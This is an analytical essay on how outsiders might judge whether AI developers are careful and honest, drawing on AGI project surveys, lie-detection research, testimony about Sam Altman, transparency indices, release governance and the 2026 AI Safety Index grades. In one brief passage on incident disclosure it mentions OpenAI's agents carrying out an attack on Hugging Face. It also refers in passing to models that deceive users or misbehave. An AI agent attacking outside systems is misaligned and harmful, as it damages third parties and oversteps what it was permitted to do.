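Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) published a paraphrased transcript of a phone call they had that May about the Singularity Institute. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped create Skype, thought the chance of dying in an AGI disaster was in double digits and compared the Institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei, then a young physicist, was also on the call.

He doubted that the comparison made sense. He said the Institute's ideas of "friendly AI" and "unfriendly AI" were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. There might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what people expected. The actions they associated with defusing it might even be the ones most likely to set it off.

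Ten years later Amodei co-founded Anthropic, which presents itself as an AI safety company, and Tallinn led its first large investment round. A listener in 2011 who sorted people by whether they believed in friendly AI would have put the two men on opposite sides, and might have concluded that Amodei would never take the danger seriously.

A more careful listener would have noticed that he objected to the concept without saying whether the danger was real. His reason was that the idea wasn't concrete enough to guide anyone's work. In 2016 he was lead author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described accidents in the terms of ordinary machine learning, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because it isn't penalised for doing so. That fits what he said in 2011, though the connection is much easier to see in hindsight.

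His remark about setting off the bomb is now awkward for him. Anthropic's critics say something similar about the company, which its founders started because they were worried about AI and which is now one of the leaders in the race to build it. So his words would have told a listener that he thought for himself about the risk. They gave no hint that he would run an AI company, or of how he would behave under competition once he did. (The wording may not be exactly his, either, since Karnofsky and Tallinn edited the transcript.)

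The call was more informative about where progress would come from. Amodei thought that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon change everyone's opinion about the nature of intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted that any such company except Google would do so, and said he would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups. Both were partly right, since Google's research did change people's opinions, and DeepMind was an AGI start-up whose chief executive had a doctorate in neuroscience. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind, so he may have relied on more than general reasoning.

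Karnofsky suggested a way to assess ability without relying on impressions of how clever people were. If the Institute had unique insights into AGI, he said, it should be able to produce useful innovations along the way, in speech recognition or translation for example. Tallinn answered that this was like demanding that the cure for a terminal disease also be useful for something else. His objection was reasonable for safety research, which may have no commercial by-products, but Karnofsky's test was a good way to predict who would build powerful AI. DeepMind and OpenAI both produced systems that impressed people outside the field long before anyone could call them close to AGI, whereas the Institute produced none.

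### Counting AGI projects

These cases are easy to pick out now because the people in them became famous. A fairer test is to start with a list of projects compiled before the outcome was known. In *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, Baum (2017) tried to list every active AGI project and found 45. According to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where he worked, he searched 11 earlier technical surveys, several years of the field's journal and conference papers, two online lists and the web.

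*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) added searches of Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, where programmers share code. It found 72 active projects in 37 countries. At least 70 had been active in 2017, so the original search had missed more than a third of them, mostly small ones.

Both surveys recorded the same seven attributes for each project. The table gives the main counts for 2020.

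| Attribute | Main counts, out of 72 projects |
| --- | --- |
| Type of institution | 39 at least partly in private corporations, 15 in universities |
| Open-source code | 33 publish some, 5 supply it on request |
| Military connections | 9 |
| Nationality | 32 led from the United States, 5 from China |
| Stated goals | 38 to benefit humanity, 26 to advance knowledge, 3 to make a profit |
| Engagement with safety | 18 active, 12 moderate, 4 dismissive, 38 unknown |
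| Size | 4 large, 2 medium-large, 66 smaller |

The projects' stated goals are the least believable part of what they publish. Only three projects said they wanted to make a profit, although 45 belonged to companies. Fitzgerald and colleagues warn that published goals may not be the real ones, and that some projects may be reckless while "presenting a responsible, ethical front to the public". They used only published information, so they could not check.

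DeepMind and OpenAI were on both lists and mattered more over the following years than any other project listed. An outsider in 2020 could have asked which attributes set them apart from the other 70.

| Attribute | DeepMind and OpenAI | The other 70 projects | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large | Both | 2 (3%) | 35 |
| Active or moderate on safety | Both | 28 (40%) | 2.5 |
| Stated aim of benefiting humanity | Both | 36 (51%) | 1.9 |
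| Based in a company | Both | 43 (61%) | 1.6 |
| Military connection | Neither | 9 (13%) | 0 |

The ratio here is for identifying important projects rather than careful ones. There were only two important projects, so the figures are very rough, but size did so much better than every other predictor that the difference still matters. An outsider who had watched only the four large projects would have seen both important ones. The other two large projects, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, tried to simulate brains and have since ended. Size wasn't a completely independent predictor, because the survey's measure of it included a project's funding and achievements as well as its staff.

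An outsider looking for projects that neglected safety would have passed over DeepMind and OpenAI, which were both engaged with it. Most of the projects with no visible interest in safety were too small to build anything dangerous. Looking for exceptional individuals wouldn't have worked well either. In 2008, Yudkowsky put Steve Omohundro among the few AGI researchers on a level with Norvig and McCarthy. By 2020, Omohundro was chief scientist of AIBrain, a company that the survey classed as small to medium.

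The survey's biggest weakness was its choice of which projects to count. It left out projects that worked only on deep learning unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. It therefore classed Google Brain as mainly a narrow AI project, three years after Google Brain researchers had helped to invent the transformer. It also found no AGI project at Alibaba or Amazon. Alibaba later released the Qwen models, which are among the most widely used open models in the world. Another 39 projects described themselves as working on AGI, or something close to it, but showed little or no sign of doing so.

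Builders' statements about their aims were thus misleading in both directions, even on the simple question of whether they were building AGI. Some of the most important work came from people who didn't use the term. Any list also goes out of date quickly. Anthropic didn't exist when the survey came out, and its founders then worked for a project the survey had counted.

### How well people detect lies

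Once outsiders have narrowed the field to a few capable builders, they may still want to know whether the people in charge are honest. Many of us think we can tell by watching someone talk.

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), by Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo, combined the results of 206 studies with more than 24,000 judges. The judges had to say whether a person was lying, without special equipment or training. They were right 54% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They correctly identified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

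In these studies, a judge's belief that someone was lying was weak evidence that they were. Judges took 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies, which is a likelihood ratio of 1.2. An outsider who put the chance that a chief executive was lying at 50%, then watched the interview and felt sure of it, should raise that estimate only to about 55%.

Most of the judges watched strangers make short statements about unimportant things. A lie about a dangerous AI might be harder to tell calmly. But Bond and DePaulo also found that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive even when they are telling the truth, so an honest executive whose company is at stake could easily look like a liar.

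People detect lies better when they have something to check a statement against. In a 2002 study by Hee Sun Park and colleagues, students described lies they had uncovered in their own lives. They had mostly relied on information from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie, and had rarely caught it from the liar's manner. Outsiders who want to judge a builder's honesty should therefore spend their time on documents and former colleagues, and very little on interviewing the builder.

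### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

Even a good test does badly when the people it is meant to find are rare. In *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the US National Research Council imagined a government giving lie detector tests to 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. It assumed the test was more accurate than the evidence suggested it would be in practice.

If the examiners set the test to catch 80% of the spies, they would catch eight of the ten, but 1,598 innocent employees would also fail. If they set it so that only 39 innocent employees failed, eight of the spies would pass.

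The same arithmetic applies to a search for dangerous AI researchers. Suppose 10 out of 10,000 researchers would knowingly do something catastrophic and lie about it. The last row below uses the accuracy of Bond and DePaulo's unaided judges.

| Method | Dangerous people flagged, out of 10 | Others flagged, out of 9,990 | Chance that a flagged person is dangerous |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lie detector, set to catch most | 8 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
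| Lie detector, set to avoid false alarms | 2 | 39 | 5% |
| Watching people talk | About 5 | About 3,900 | 0.1% |

Someone who judged researchers by watching them talk would accuse more than 800 innocent people for each dangerous researcher they caught, and would miss half of the dangerous ones.

Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes dangerous researchers know they are dangerous. The young Yudkowsky didn't, by his own account, and neither would the sincere optimists in Bostrom and colleagues' model. If only two of the ten were lying, a perfect lie detector would miss the other eight, who were honestly mistaken.

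False alarms matter less if the response is mild. It might be reasonable to ask 1,606 people to get a second reviewer for their riskiest experiments, though banning them all from AI research to stop eight would be absurd. A second test would also help if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. If the examiners gave an equally accurate second test to everyone who failed the first, about six spies and 256 innocent employees would fail both, which raises the chance that a flagged person is a spy from 0.5% to 2.4%. Rumours about a researcher seldom provide an independent check, since several people may be repeating one story.

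Judging character makes much more sense in a small group of people who already have the power to do harm. Suppose an outsider thinks a third of the people running leading labs would hide a serious safety problem. A test that flags 80% of those people and 16% of the others, like the more sensitive lie detector setting, would be correct for about 71% of the people it flags. The same test gives more reliable flags here because it is no longer being used to find ten people among 10,000. It therefore makes sense to identify capable projects first, which the surveys suggest outsiders can do fairly well, and then examine their leaders' honesty.

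### The evidence about Sam Altman

Altman's honesty has been publicly examined more than any other AI leader's. When OpenAI's board fired him on 17 November 2023, it said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples.

Toner said in 2024 that OpenAI's directors had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter. She also said that Altman hadn't told them he owned OpenAI's start-up fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A defender could attribute the first two, which were omissions, to carelessness. The inaccurate information is more serious, because the board couldn't supervise safety without knowing what the processes were.

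More came out under oath in Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its charitable purpose. Sutskever, who had voted for the firing, confirmed in an October 2025 deposition that he had accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" in a 52-page memo written for the independent directors. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, had given him much of the material, and he admitted that he hadn't checked some of it with the people involved. Murati testified that Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had said a new model didn't need to go before the company's deployment safety board. Altman defended his honesty in his testimony at the 2026 trial.

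In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its finding. Altman and OpenAI won because of timing, so the verdict doesn't show whether Altman had been honest with his directors.

Altman's defenders also have a reasonable case. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and brought him back. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed the firing for the new board, attributed it to a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. Two of the new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, wrote that they had found him "highly forthcoming". Altman said he had handled normal boardroom disputes clumsily, which would explain some of the complaints.

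All of these defenders had a stake in the outcome. Many employees were about to sell shares at a price that depended on the company surviving, and even Sutskever signed their letter. OpenAI published only a summary of WilmerHale's findings. Taylor and Summers had joined the board as part of the deal that brought Altman back. On the other side, Musk runs a competing company, and Toner and McCauley had lost their seats in the dispute.

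The witnesses against Altman also overlap. The memo relied heavily on Murati, and the directors relied partly on the memo, so they aren't three independent sources. But the directors knew firsthand what he had told them about ChatGPT and the fund. Murati was describing her own conversation with him, and according to accounts of the firing, she checked with the company's top lawyer, who denied having said what Altman claimed. People usually uncover lies through this kind of evidence. I think it's more likely than not that Altman misled colleagues on several occasions, but I'm much less certain that he did it as often as the memo claimed.

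Outsiders took years to learn this much. Sutskever testified that he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the firing. During that time, Altman was giving interviews and speaking to Congress about the dangers of AI, and people watching had almost no chance of learning what worried his colleagues. Much of the detail is public only because a billionaire sued the company and his lawyers could question witnesses under oath.

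### What honesty says about safety

A dishonest chief executive would do harm by weakening the checks that are supposed to catch a bad system, not by making the model behave any worse. If Altman did mislead Murati about the safety board, the model had the same faults it would have had after a review, except for any the review would have led OpenAI to fix. WilmerHale also concluded that the old directors hadn't fired him over the safety of OpenAI's products.

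Suppose reviewers stop 90% of dangerous releases when they have accurate information and none when someone has misled them. If the chief executive misleads them a quarter of the time, the share of dangerous releases that gets through rises from 10% to 32.5%. These figures are invented, but they show how a fairly honest person who lies occasionally could cause a safety process to let through more than three times as many dangerous releases as it appears to.

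How much danger this adds depends on how often the company builds something dangerous in the first place.

| Systems that are dangerous before review | Dangerous and released, honest leader | Dangerous and released, leader who misleads reviewers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 5% | 16% |

At either company, the dishonest leader releases dangerous systems about three times as often as the honest one. But the second company's honest leader still releases them about 15 times as often as the first company's dishonest leader. To decide which company to worry about, someone would need to know which row each belongs in. They can't learn that from the testimony about Altman, because the witnesses described meetings and messages rather than how OpenAI's models behave.

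## What publication practice and internal governance reveal

Most of what outsiders know about how an AI model behaves comes from its builder, which decides what to publish. A company that hides its methods may be keeping dangerous knowledge from careless rivals, or it may be protecting its profits or covering up poor safety work.

### Why secrecy is hard to interpret

Bostrom, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined the trade-off at a time when researchers at Google, Facebook and Microsoft regularly published their latest work. Openness lets outsiders look for faults. Bostrom thought this might help safety more than capability, because a builder soon finds out if its system can't do a task but can wrongly believe for much longer that the system is safe.

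Publishing methods also helps rivals catch up. Bostrom imagined a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test after the rest of the AI is finished. A lab with a one-year lead could do this work and still be ahead. If publishing its methods had cut the lead to three months, the lab would have to skip the work or let a rival overtake it.

Bostrom concluded that builders should share safety techniques as long as this doesn't reveal too much else, and he generally welcomed openness about goals and plans. He was much less sure about sharing algorithms and code, especially once AI becomes powerful enough to be dangerous. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Krakovna wrote that people in AI safety disagreed about openness and that many people feared concentrating the power to create AGI in a few hands.

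Two equally careful builders could therefore choose opposite policies on publishing their methods. Careless builders could also choose either policy, because secrecy protects their profits and openness helps them hire researchers, who like to build a reputation by publishing. An outsider can learn very little about whether a lab is careful just from knowing that it publishes its methods.

### Methods, weights, safety tests and incidents

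Builders can decide separately whether to make their methods, model weights, safety tests and incidents public. A company that keeps its training method secret can still publish how often its model deceives users.

Releasing a model's weights suggests that the builder either thinks the model is fairly harmless or cares more about wide access than about being able to withdraw it. Keeping them private suggests little, since most companies make money by selling access. It is more useful to know whether the builder tested what the model could do after somebody removed its safeguards. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity, and published the results.

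Withholding safety test results is harder to justify, because a failure rate doesn't tell a competitor how to build the model. Some details, such as test questions about making a virus, need to stay private, but the company can still publish the score. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, almost all leading developers report results on capability benchmarks, but few report results on responsible AI benchmarks. Publishing a bad result is better evidence of candour than publishing a good one, because a company that wanted only to advertise would have left the bad result out.

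Incident reports can make an honest company look worse than a secretive one. Suppose one company has ten serious incidents and publishes nine, while another has 30 and publishes three. Judged by published incidents alone, the first company would seem three times as dangerous, even though it had a third as many. Disclosure is most informative when nobody else would have found out. OpenAI could hardly have kept its agents' attack secret, because Hugging Face, the target, knew about it.

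### How OpenAI became less open

When OpenAI launched in December 2015, it promised to strongly encourage its researchers to publish their work, "whether as papers, blog posts, or code" (quoted in Fortune, 2015). About three weeks later, Sutskever emailed his co-founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He wrote that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange after Musk sued the company.

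Sutskever's reason for eventually becoming less open was partly about safety. He argued that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. But in another part of the email, quoted by UPI (2024), he called sharing everything the right strategy for now "for recruitment purposes". Outsiders in 2016 could easily have mistaken this hiring strategy for a commitment to openness on principle. Bostrom had pointed out that a builder that can stop being open whenever it likes hasn't credibly committed to sharing the benefits of AI.

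In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 language model because people might misuse it, then released it that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Caution is a fairly good explanation for the delay, since OpenAI had no product based on the model to protect.

By 2023 OpenAI had a product to protect. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing both competition and safety. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe for producing magic’*, reports that Sutskever said the main reason was competition, and that he expected safety to become an important reason later, when models were more capable.

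OpenAI kept GPT-4's methods secret but published its safety tests and described many of the model's dangers in a system card. Bostrom would have advised roughly the same, but OpenAI's main motive for the secrecy was commercial, by its chief scientist's own account. An outsider would therefore have been mostly wrong to take the secrecy as a sign of caution, and the system card makes it hard to read as concealment either.

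### A silent company and some open ones

Sutskever's next company, Safe Superintelligence, has told the public much less. By the time of his November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, it had raised about $3 billion, released no product and published almost nothing technical. Under Yudkowsky's six dimensions, secrecy about methods would count in its favour, and a company that hasn't released a model has no system card to publish.

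But fear of spreading capability doesn't explain why a company would say so little about its safety plans, since it could describe who is able to stop its research, or which test results would make it pause, without helping anyone build a superintelligence. One innocent explanation is that it doesn't yet know enough about its eventual design to have a detailed plan. Sutskever also told Patel that he had come to think it more important to release AI gradually, so that people could see what it was like. If he does, outsiders will have more to judge.

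Some developers do nearly the opposite, releasing their weights but publishing little about safety. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and people downloaded it for eight months before the company published a detailed safety evaluation with the *Nature* version of its paper. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that DeepSeek and Alibaba still had no published safety framework, though it credited Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

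The innocent explanation is that outsiders can test an open model for themselves, but they can do so only after the release, when the developer can no longer take it back. A company that publishes its tests of a closed model late can still withdraw the product if the tests reveal a serious fault.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and several other universities scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators to measure how much they disclose (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*). Thirty-four indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model itself, and 36 cover how people use it and what the company does about problems. Two researchers scored each company separately on every indicator and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct or add to the record,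 and scores rose by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average score | Highest score | Who gathered the information |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |

In 2025, IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that Meta and Mistral fell the most, Meta from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18.

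The fall in the average from 58 to 41 exaggerates how much more secretive companies became. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. They also added four low-scoring companies, without which the average would have been about 49. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) also found that only 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% in 2024.

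Releasing weights doesn't guarantee openness about anything else. Among companies that release weights, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30.

A company can score well on disclosure without being safe. It earns points for disclosing how much water it used in training, for example, which has nothing to do with whether the model will deceive anyone. An outsider interested in safety would learn more from the answers to particular questions, such as whether anyone outside the company tested the model before release. None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much their training data overlapped with their tests, so a model that did well on those tests might have seen the answers before.

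### Late and missing system cards

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a document much like a system card, about three weeks later. British lawmakers complained that this broke a public commitment. Google had called the early release experimental. OpenAI launched its Deep Research agent that February and also took about three weeks to publish a system card. It published none for GPT-4.1 in April, telling TechCrunch that the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July and its model card in August.

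Meta didn't publish a technical report for Llama 4, although it did publish a shorter model card.

A company that finished its safety tests before a release should need only days to write them up. A delay of several weeks therefore suggests that the tests weren't finished or that publishing them wasn't a priority. Either is a bad sign, but unfinished tests are much worse. An outsider can sometimes tell which happened from the dates of the tests and the version of the model the company tested.

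OpenAI's excuse for not publishing safety evidence for GPT-4.1 is reasonable if the model was no more dangerous than one it had already tested. However, the company decided the evidence wasn't needed without publishing anything to support that judgment. One late card is also easier to forgive than repeated delays.

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest models to publish a report by the time they release a new model. A missing report is now harder to excuse, but publishing one is weaker evidence of care than it was, because careless companies have to do it too. Outsiders will learn more from whether a report includes results the company would rather not have published.

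### Who can stop a release

A safety team's warnings matter only if someone who can stop a release listens to them. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, but the company's leaders can overrule it, a power the Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to remove. A board committee can also halt a release, and OpenAI agreed to preserve that power when it restructured in 2025 after negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

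The Institute couldn't establish which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no procedure connecting failed tests to release decisions, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust own no shares in the company and can choose a majority of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement without the trustees' consent, so the trust is most useful in disputes where too few shareholders care enough to override it.

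Formal powers can also fail in practice. OpenAI's old board used its legal right to fire Altman, but reinstated him after the staff revolted. An outsider should look for cases in which a safety body stopped something executives wanted. If there are none, the body may be powerless, or it may never have needed to object.

The number of safety staff is useful mainly for spotting extremes. A company with no safety staff can't be doing much safety work, but companies can inflate the number by counting people who keep a chatbot from swearing. The number can also rise while safety researchers become a smaller share of the company. If a company goes from 100 safety researchers among 1,000 employees to 150 among 5,000, it can truthfully announce a 50% increase even though their share fell from 10% to 3%.

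Changes in one team are easier to interpret. Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that about half of the roughly 30 people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had left. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record, which doesn't contradict him.

### Whether staff can speak

In May 2024, Vox revealed that OpenAI's exit agreement barred departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from disclosing that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign could lose equity they had already earned, which for many was most of their wealth. Altman said he hadn't known about the threat to people's equity and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents that contained such provisions and bore his signature. He may have signed them without reading them closely, but either way the company had strong leverage over its critics.

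These agreements reduce how much an outsider can learn from former employees' silence. Suppose ten people leave a company, and each has a 20% chance of criticising it in public if it is careless and a 2% chance if it is careful. When they are free to speak, all ten are about 7.6 times as likely to stay silent if the company is careful. If an exit agreement cuts both chances to a tenth of those values, they are only about 1.2 times as likely to. The numbers are invented, and people who leave together may not decide independently. Anyone reassured by the silence of OpenAI's former staff before May 2024 gave it too much weight.

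OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and later published a policy for staff who want to raise concerns. In July 2024, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had included similar terms. He said Anthropic had stopped using such terms routinely and wouldn't enforce the old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

Other companies have changed less. The Future of Life Institute thought Meta's written whistleblowing policy was reasonable, but criticised the company for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director. In 2025 Meta had obtained an order that stopped her from promoting a memoir critical of the company.

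Since January 2026, California law has barred large AI developers from retaliating against employees who work on serious risks for reporting a catastrophic danger to the authorities. Developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report such dangers internally. Employees still have to keep ordinary trade secrets, so they may be able to call a company reckless but not to publish the test result that would prove it.

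### What a resignation can show

Leike's resignation from OpenAI was informative because he made a claim others could check. He said his team had struggled to get computing power, and Kahn's sources later supported him. He then joined Anthropic, a competitor, which gave him a reason to criticise OpenAI, but Kahn's sources make his account much easier to believe.

General warnings are harder to use because they don't help anyone choose between companies. Miles Brundage, who led the two papers on auditing discussed earlier, left OpenAI in October 2024. He wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready for AGI, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would disagree. He also wanted more freedom to publish. OpenAI said it supported his decision to leave. His statement is good evidence that well-informed people thought the industry was unprepared, but not that one company was safer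 than another.

In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who had led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". He was worried about AI and several other crises. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, including inside the company, but didn't give an example. Anthropic thanked him for his research and pointed out, correctly, that he hadn't been its head of safety. That is relevant to how much he knew, but it doesn't answer his complaint about values.

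That month Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who had worked on early safety policies, left OpenAI over its decision to put advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared the company would come under pressure to exploit what users had told ChatGPT in private. OpenAI said advertisers wouldn't see people's conversations or influence the answers. Her objection was specific enough for outsiders to check over the following years, though it concerned privacy and manipulation more than catastrophe.

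The people who resign from a company and criticize it publicly are a selected sample. Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers, of whom 15 leave in a year and three publish complaints. Newspapers will report on those three. The other 97 may disagree with them, or may agree but need the salary or hope to improve things from inside. People with savings and other job offers can afford to resign in protest, so wealthy and well-known researchers are probably over-represented among the critics.

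Friendly farewells are no more reliable. When Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that he was confident it would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial" under Altman and his colleagues. Months earlier, he had written the memo accusing Altman of lying. He may have changed his mind, but an outsider who read only the farewell would not have known about the accusation.

An employee's departure can also make a company more dangerous, whatever the reason for it. If the staff most willing to object leave, there will be less resistance the next time the company considers releasing a model whose safety is in doubt.

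### Signals an outsider can use

The table collects the signals discussed above. An act that a careless builder would find expensive is harder to fake.

| Signal | What it suggests | How easily a builder can fake it | Innocent or alternative explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its methods secret | Almost nothing on its own | Very easily | It may be protecting profits or limiting the spread of dangerous knowledge |
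| Releases weights without safety tests | It gives little weight to misuse | Nobody would want to | The model may be too weak to do much harm |
| Publishes bad test results | Candour, and some real testing | With difficulty, though it can choose mild failures | The law may require it, or the results may have been about to leak |
| Publishes its system card late | Unfinished tests or a low priority for safety | Nobody would want to | The release may have been limited, or the model a small update |
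| Reports incidents that nobody else knew about | Honesty, and monitoring that works | With difficulty | It may want to look candid before a larger problem emerges |
| Has a safety body that can stop a release | Some protection against executives | Easily on paper, but not if the body has used the power | A body that never objects may have had no reason to |
| Lets former staff criticise it | Less to hide | With difficulty, once people have left | The law may leave it no choice |
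| Loses safety staff who make specific complaints | A real internal dispute | A rival could encourage it, but other staff can check the claims | The person may have lost a reasonable argument |

A lone researcher has no safety committee to overrule or staff to silence, so only the signals about publication apply directly. An outsider can still ask whether former collaborators speak freely and whether anyone else, such as a funder or the owner of the computers, could stop the work. Goertzel does fairly well on candour because he told Shapira about his OmegaClaw agent's failures. But he had put the agent on GitHub, so he couldn't withdraw it if it proved dangerous.

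## Do labs that look safer build safer systems?

An outsider could use signals like these to rank every large AI company. The Future of Life Institute already publishes such a ranking, the AI Safety Index. To decide from it which company to worry about, people need to know whether companies with better grades build AI systems that behave better.

### The July 2026 grades

The fourth edition of the index, published in July 2026, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains. The Institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F, each in the domains closest to their expertise. The Institute averaged their grades within each domain, then averaged the domain scores to get each company's overall score.

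| Company | Overall | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
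| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small differences in these grades mean very little. OpenAI's overall score fell only from 2.31 to 2.28 between December 2025 and July 2026, but its letter in the table went from C+ to C. (The text of the same report still calls it a C+.)

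One of the Future of Life Institute's main findings is that companies' stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". It bases this on differences between what leaders say and how their companies do business and lobby. For example, reviewers contrasted the public messages of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's conduct on policy, which they found largely uncooperative. OpenAI's Greg Brockman co-founded a political group that has raised more than $125 million to fight what it considers burdensome AI regulation, including mandatory safety tests before release. OpenAI says it doesn't directly fund such groups, and it endorsed the Illinois audit law.

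This is good evidence that a company can talk about safety while lobbying against safety rules. It is less useful for judging whether companies with worried leaders test their models more thoroughly. An outsider can look into that by comparing the leaders' words with the Risk Assessment grades.

### Worried leaders and risk testing

The Risk Assessment domain covers whether a company tested its main model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and whether it let outsiders test the model too. The reviewers were supposed to grade companies' actions and ignore their promises. The table below sorts the companies by what their leaders have said about extreme risks, using statements the Institute collected in an appendix.

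| Company | What its leaders have said | Public attitude | Risk Assessment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei gives a catastrophic outcome a chance of roughly 25% | Alarmed | C+ |
| OpenAI | Sam Altman signed a public statement on the risk of extinction, though he has since sounded more optimistic | Alarmed | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Hassabis and Shane Legg signed the same statement | Alarmed | C+ |
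| xAI | Elon Musk told a jury in 2026 that AI "could kill us all" | Alarmed | D- |
| Z.ai | Its chief executive signed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it is safe | Alarmed | F |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg has played down long-term risks, but his AI chief, Alexandr Wang, has warned about bioweapons | Mixed | D+ |
| DeepSeek | Its chief executive rarely speaks in public, though a researcher has warned of dangerous effects on society | Mostly silent | F |
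| Alibaba Cloud | Its leaders rarely discuss the subject | Mostly silent | F |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch says warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics" | Dismissive | F |

On the Institute's scale, a C+ is worth 2.3 points, a D+ 1.3, a D- 0.7 and an F 0. The five companies with alarmed leaders average 1.5 and the other four 0.3, so an outsider who trusted the alarmed leaders would have done better than one who chose at random.

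But the grades behind that average varied widely. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all got a C+, while xAI and Z.ai did badly. Musk called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014, long before he founded xAI. Yet one reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, including a lack of data on whether its model could do AI research. Z.ai published a score on one hacking benchmark but gave no details of any tests for biological or chemical dangers.

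The result also depends on how one classifies each leader. Altman has told Congress that requiring government approval for new models would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, and he talks much less about extinction than he once did. Moving OpenAI to the "mixed" group halves the gap between the alarmed companies and the rest, from 1.2 points to 0.6. Only Mistral's leader is plainly dismissive, so there is no group of dismissive companies to compare the others with.

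Factors other than their leaders' worries could also explain why three companies did best. All three have a lot of money and build some of the most capable models, which gives them the means and more reason to test for dangerous abilities. California requires the largest developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments, while the Institute found no binding national rule in China on assessing these risks. An American company and a Chinese one could therefore publish very different amounts even if their leaders were equally worried. Money and location don't explain why xAI did worse, though, because it is also rich and American.

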